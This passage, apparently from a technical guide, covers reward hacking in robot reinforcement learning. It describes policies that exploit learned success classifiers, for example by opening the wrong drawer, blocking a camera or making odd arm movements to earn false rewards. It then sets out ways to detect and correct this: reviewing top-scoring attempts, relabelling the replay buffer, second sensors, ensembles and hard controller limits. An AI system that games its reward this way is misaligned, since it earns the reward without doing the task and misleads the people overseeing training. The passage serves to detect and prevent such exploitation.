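RLinf has a related rule for data collection. The arm must stay at its target position for 20 consecutive steps before an attempt counts as a success. The rule uses the arm's measured position instead of a classifier and is meant to collect more varied success frames. It is not evidence that a similar rule would prevent reward exploitation.

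### Checking what the reward pays for

During training, the highest-scoring attempts are the most informative to review. Singh and colleagues report that asking a person to label the highest-scoring images worked best, and that asking about the most uncertain ones did not work very well. Watching the 16 highest-scoring attempts in one of the *CriticHack* drawer experiments would have revealed the wrong-drawer problem within minutes.

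A random sample of rewarded attempts also shows how common the errors are. If 10% of rewarded attempts are false successes, a sample of 20 will include at least one 88% of the time.

Another common warning sign is a reward that rises while the success rate doesn't. Comparing the two would have exposed the robot that got a classifier output of 1.0 with a peculiar arm movement. But the comparison requires a separate success count and can miss partial exploitation. In the drawer study, Luo and colleagues found that training on Robometer raised the mean Robometer score by 0.137, and training on the re-rendered reward raised it by 0.127. Success rose in both cases, but only training on Robometer made wrong-object failures much more common.

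### Correcting stored rewards

Adding a false positive to the negatives and retraining the classifier does not correct any rewards already stored in the replay buffer. The policy keeps learning from those rewards until somebody relabels them. Suppose the buffer contains 60 real successes and 40 false ones. Even if the retrained classifier rejects all 40, 40% of the stored success rewards are still wrong.

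Singh and colleagues avoid outdated rewards by rescoring old records with the current classifier. They didn't test a version with stored rewards, so the benefit is unmeasured, but rescoring takes little computation.

If the false success also ended the episode, the end marker needs correcting too, so that the program treats the episode as cut short. Otherwise the critic learns that no further reward is possible from that state, even though the robot could have gone on to finish the task.

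It is also possible to screen records before they enter the buffer. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, propose the following procedure:

1. The program trains a reward model and a value function on initial data without any exploitation.
2. When a new record's reward differs noticeably from the model's prediction, the program makes two copies of the learner and trains one with the record and one without it.
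3. It estimates the return of both resulting policies with the current reward model and value function.
4. It stores the record only if including it doesn't lower the estimate. Otherwise it discards the record and resets the environment.

If the estimates are always within $\epsilon$ of the true return, the program never accepts a record that makes the resulting policy worse by more than $2\epsilon$. In four grid worlds and three simulated movement tasks, with ten runs each, the method did about as well as training on the true reward, while ordinary learners exploited the flawed reward.

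This method would be harder to use on a real robot. The main experiments estimated returns with the simulator's true dynamics, and a real robot would need a learned model instead. The flawed rewards in the movement tasks were also sudden bonuses, such as 50 points for holding the arm in one small region, while a success classifier's errors can be more gradual. If the reward model learns to predict these errors, the new records won't look unusual and the program will accept them without a check.

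### Second sensors and second models

A second source of information helps if it fails for different reasons than the first. If the arm blocks one camera, another may still show the mug. If a photograph makes the gripper appear to hold a mug, a force reading may show that the gripper is empty. Designers can require both sources to agree before the robot receives a reward.

Suppose a classifier reports a false success in 10% of failed episodes, and a second sensor fails to catch one in five of those errors. Requiring both to agree lowers the false-success rate to 2% of failed episodes, but it also rejects some real successes. If each independently detects 95% of real successes, both do so only about 90% of the time.

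The improvement disappears when both sources have the same weakness. If a robot opens the wrong drawer, two cameras will both show a drawer opening, and the force on the gripper will be much the same as for the right one. A sensor can also mislead on its own, and Gao and colleagues point out that a closed gripper doesn't prove a secure grasp. Hugging Face's guide explains how to read motor currents, which can reveal contact or an object's weight, but its setup uses these readings as input to the policy, not the classifier. Sensor checks on a learned reward are therefore reasonable, but there is little direct evidence for them.

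Another safeguard is to train an ensemble of reward models and use the lowest score, or subtract a penalty when their scores differ. If three models score a frame from a blocked camera at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20, using the lowest score removes most of the false reward, but if they score it at 0.95, 0.94 and 0.93, it removes almost none.

Models trained on the same data are likely to make the same mistakes, which may be why the lowest-score rule helped Xu and Denil's walking robot only at first. Robometer and RoboReward were trained separately and with different methods, but both still scored wrong-drawer attempts well above the average attempt, so taking the lower of their two scores would probably not have corrected this error.

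Another check uses the same model to score an attempt twice, first with the correct instruction and then with one that names the other object, and subtracts the second score from the first. Luo and colleagues tried this on the drawer task, and it made the results worse. With the average scores from their instruction test, opening the middle drawer gets 0.679 − 0.747 = −0.068, while opening the upper drawer gets 0.619 − 0.602 = 0.017, so the difference favours the wrong drawer.

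### Limits the policy can't trade away

Physical limits should work even when the reward is completely wrong, so the controller should enforce them by blocking any command that would break them. If the reward only includes a penalty for leaving the workspace, a large enough false reward can outweigh it.

For tasks that involve contact, Luo and colleagues used an impedance controller in HIL-SERL. It moves the arm as if a spring connected it to a moving target, so the arm pushes harder the further it is from that target. The controller limits this distance. With a hypothetical stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and limit of 1 cm, the spring force can't exceed 10 newtons, whatever the policy commands.

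Hugging Face's guide adds limits on where the gripper can go and how far it can move with each command. To set the position limits, an operator moves the arm through the space the task needs while a program records the extremes. In the guide's example, these form a box of about 8 by 28 by 7 cm. The example also limits movement along each axis to 2 cm per command, or 20 cm per second at ten commands a second.

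Such bounds do not guarantee safety, contrary to the guide's claim. They limit the gripper's position, but the arm's elbow can still hit something, and the gripper can press too hard on an object inside the bounds. The bounds also have to be set for each robot. The guide's default bounds extend a metre in each direction, which barely restricts a small tabletop arm. Bigenlight likewise warns that the bounds in the banana files are placeholders.

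*Learnings from deploying Human in the Loop Reinforcement Learning (HIL-SERL) on SO-101*, a first-hand account by Kim, Saha and colleagues, suggests that tight bounds also speed up learning. The team trained a small arm to pick up a cube. With loose bounds, the arm spent a lot of time exploring empty air. It made some successful picks after 16 hours of training in simulation and about 4 more on the robot. With strict bounds around the cube and no simulation training, the team had a working policy in about 40 minutes.

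The two runs differed in more than the bounds, and the team didn't report repeated runs. A person also gave the rewards with a keyboard, so the results can't show whether tight bounds stop a policy from exploiting a classifier. They plausibly do in some cases, because an arm that can't leave a small box has fewer ways to block a camera. Kim and colleagues note that the narrow workspace also makes the method less useful in practice.

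Shadows could also affect a learned reward. In one case, the policy sometimes seemed to follow shadows, although the people training it weren't sure whether the robot was following the shadow or the shadow was following the robot. Giving those attempts no reward seemed to help more than having a person take over the arm. A success classifier trained on the same images might also have treated the shadow as a sign of success. Hugging Face's guide recommends cropping the images to remove shadows and passers-by from the background, but cropping can't remove a shadow that falls on the workspace.

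### Counting successes and harm

After training, the final test needs an independent success measure and should count harmful outcomes separately, including those in successful attempts. In the drawer study, training on Robometer raised the share of all attempts that opened the upper drawer by 15.7 percentage points. The count of wrong-object failures missed nearly a third of that increase because the robot had also opened the middle drawer in those attempts. Whether such a side effect matters depends on the task, since an extra open drawer may be harmless but a broken glass is not.

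Small tests can't support strong claims, even when every trial succeeds. If the true success rate is $p$, the probability of $n$ successes in $n$ trials is $p^n$. The lower end of the usual 95% confidence interval is the rate at which this probability equals 2.5%:

$$p_{\text{low}} = 0.025^{1/n}.$$

The same formula gives an upper limit for a harmful outcome that never occurred in the test.

| Trials | Lower limit for success if all succeed | Upper limit for harm if none occurs |
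|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 31% |
| 20 | 83% | 17% |
| 50 | 93% | 7% |
| 100 | 96% | 4% |

Showing that a harmful outcome occurs in fewer than 1% of attempts would take 368 trials without a single case.

These limits apply only to the tested policy under the tested conditions, not to a policy from a second training run. If a lab can run only 120 trials, testing one policy 120 times gives a more precise figure for that policy, but testing three separately trained policies 40 times each gives more information about the reward.
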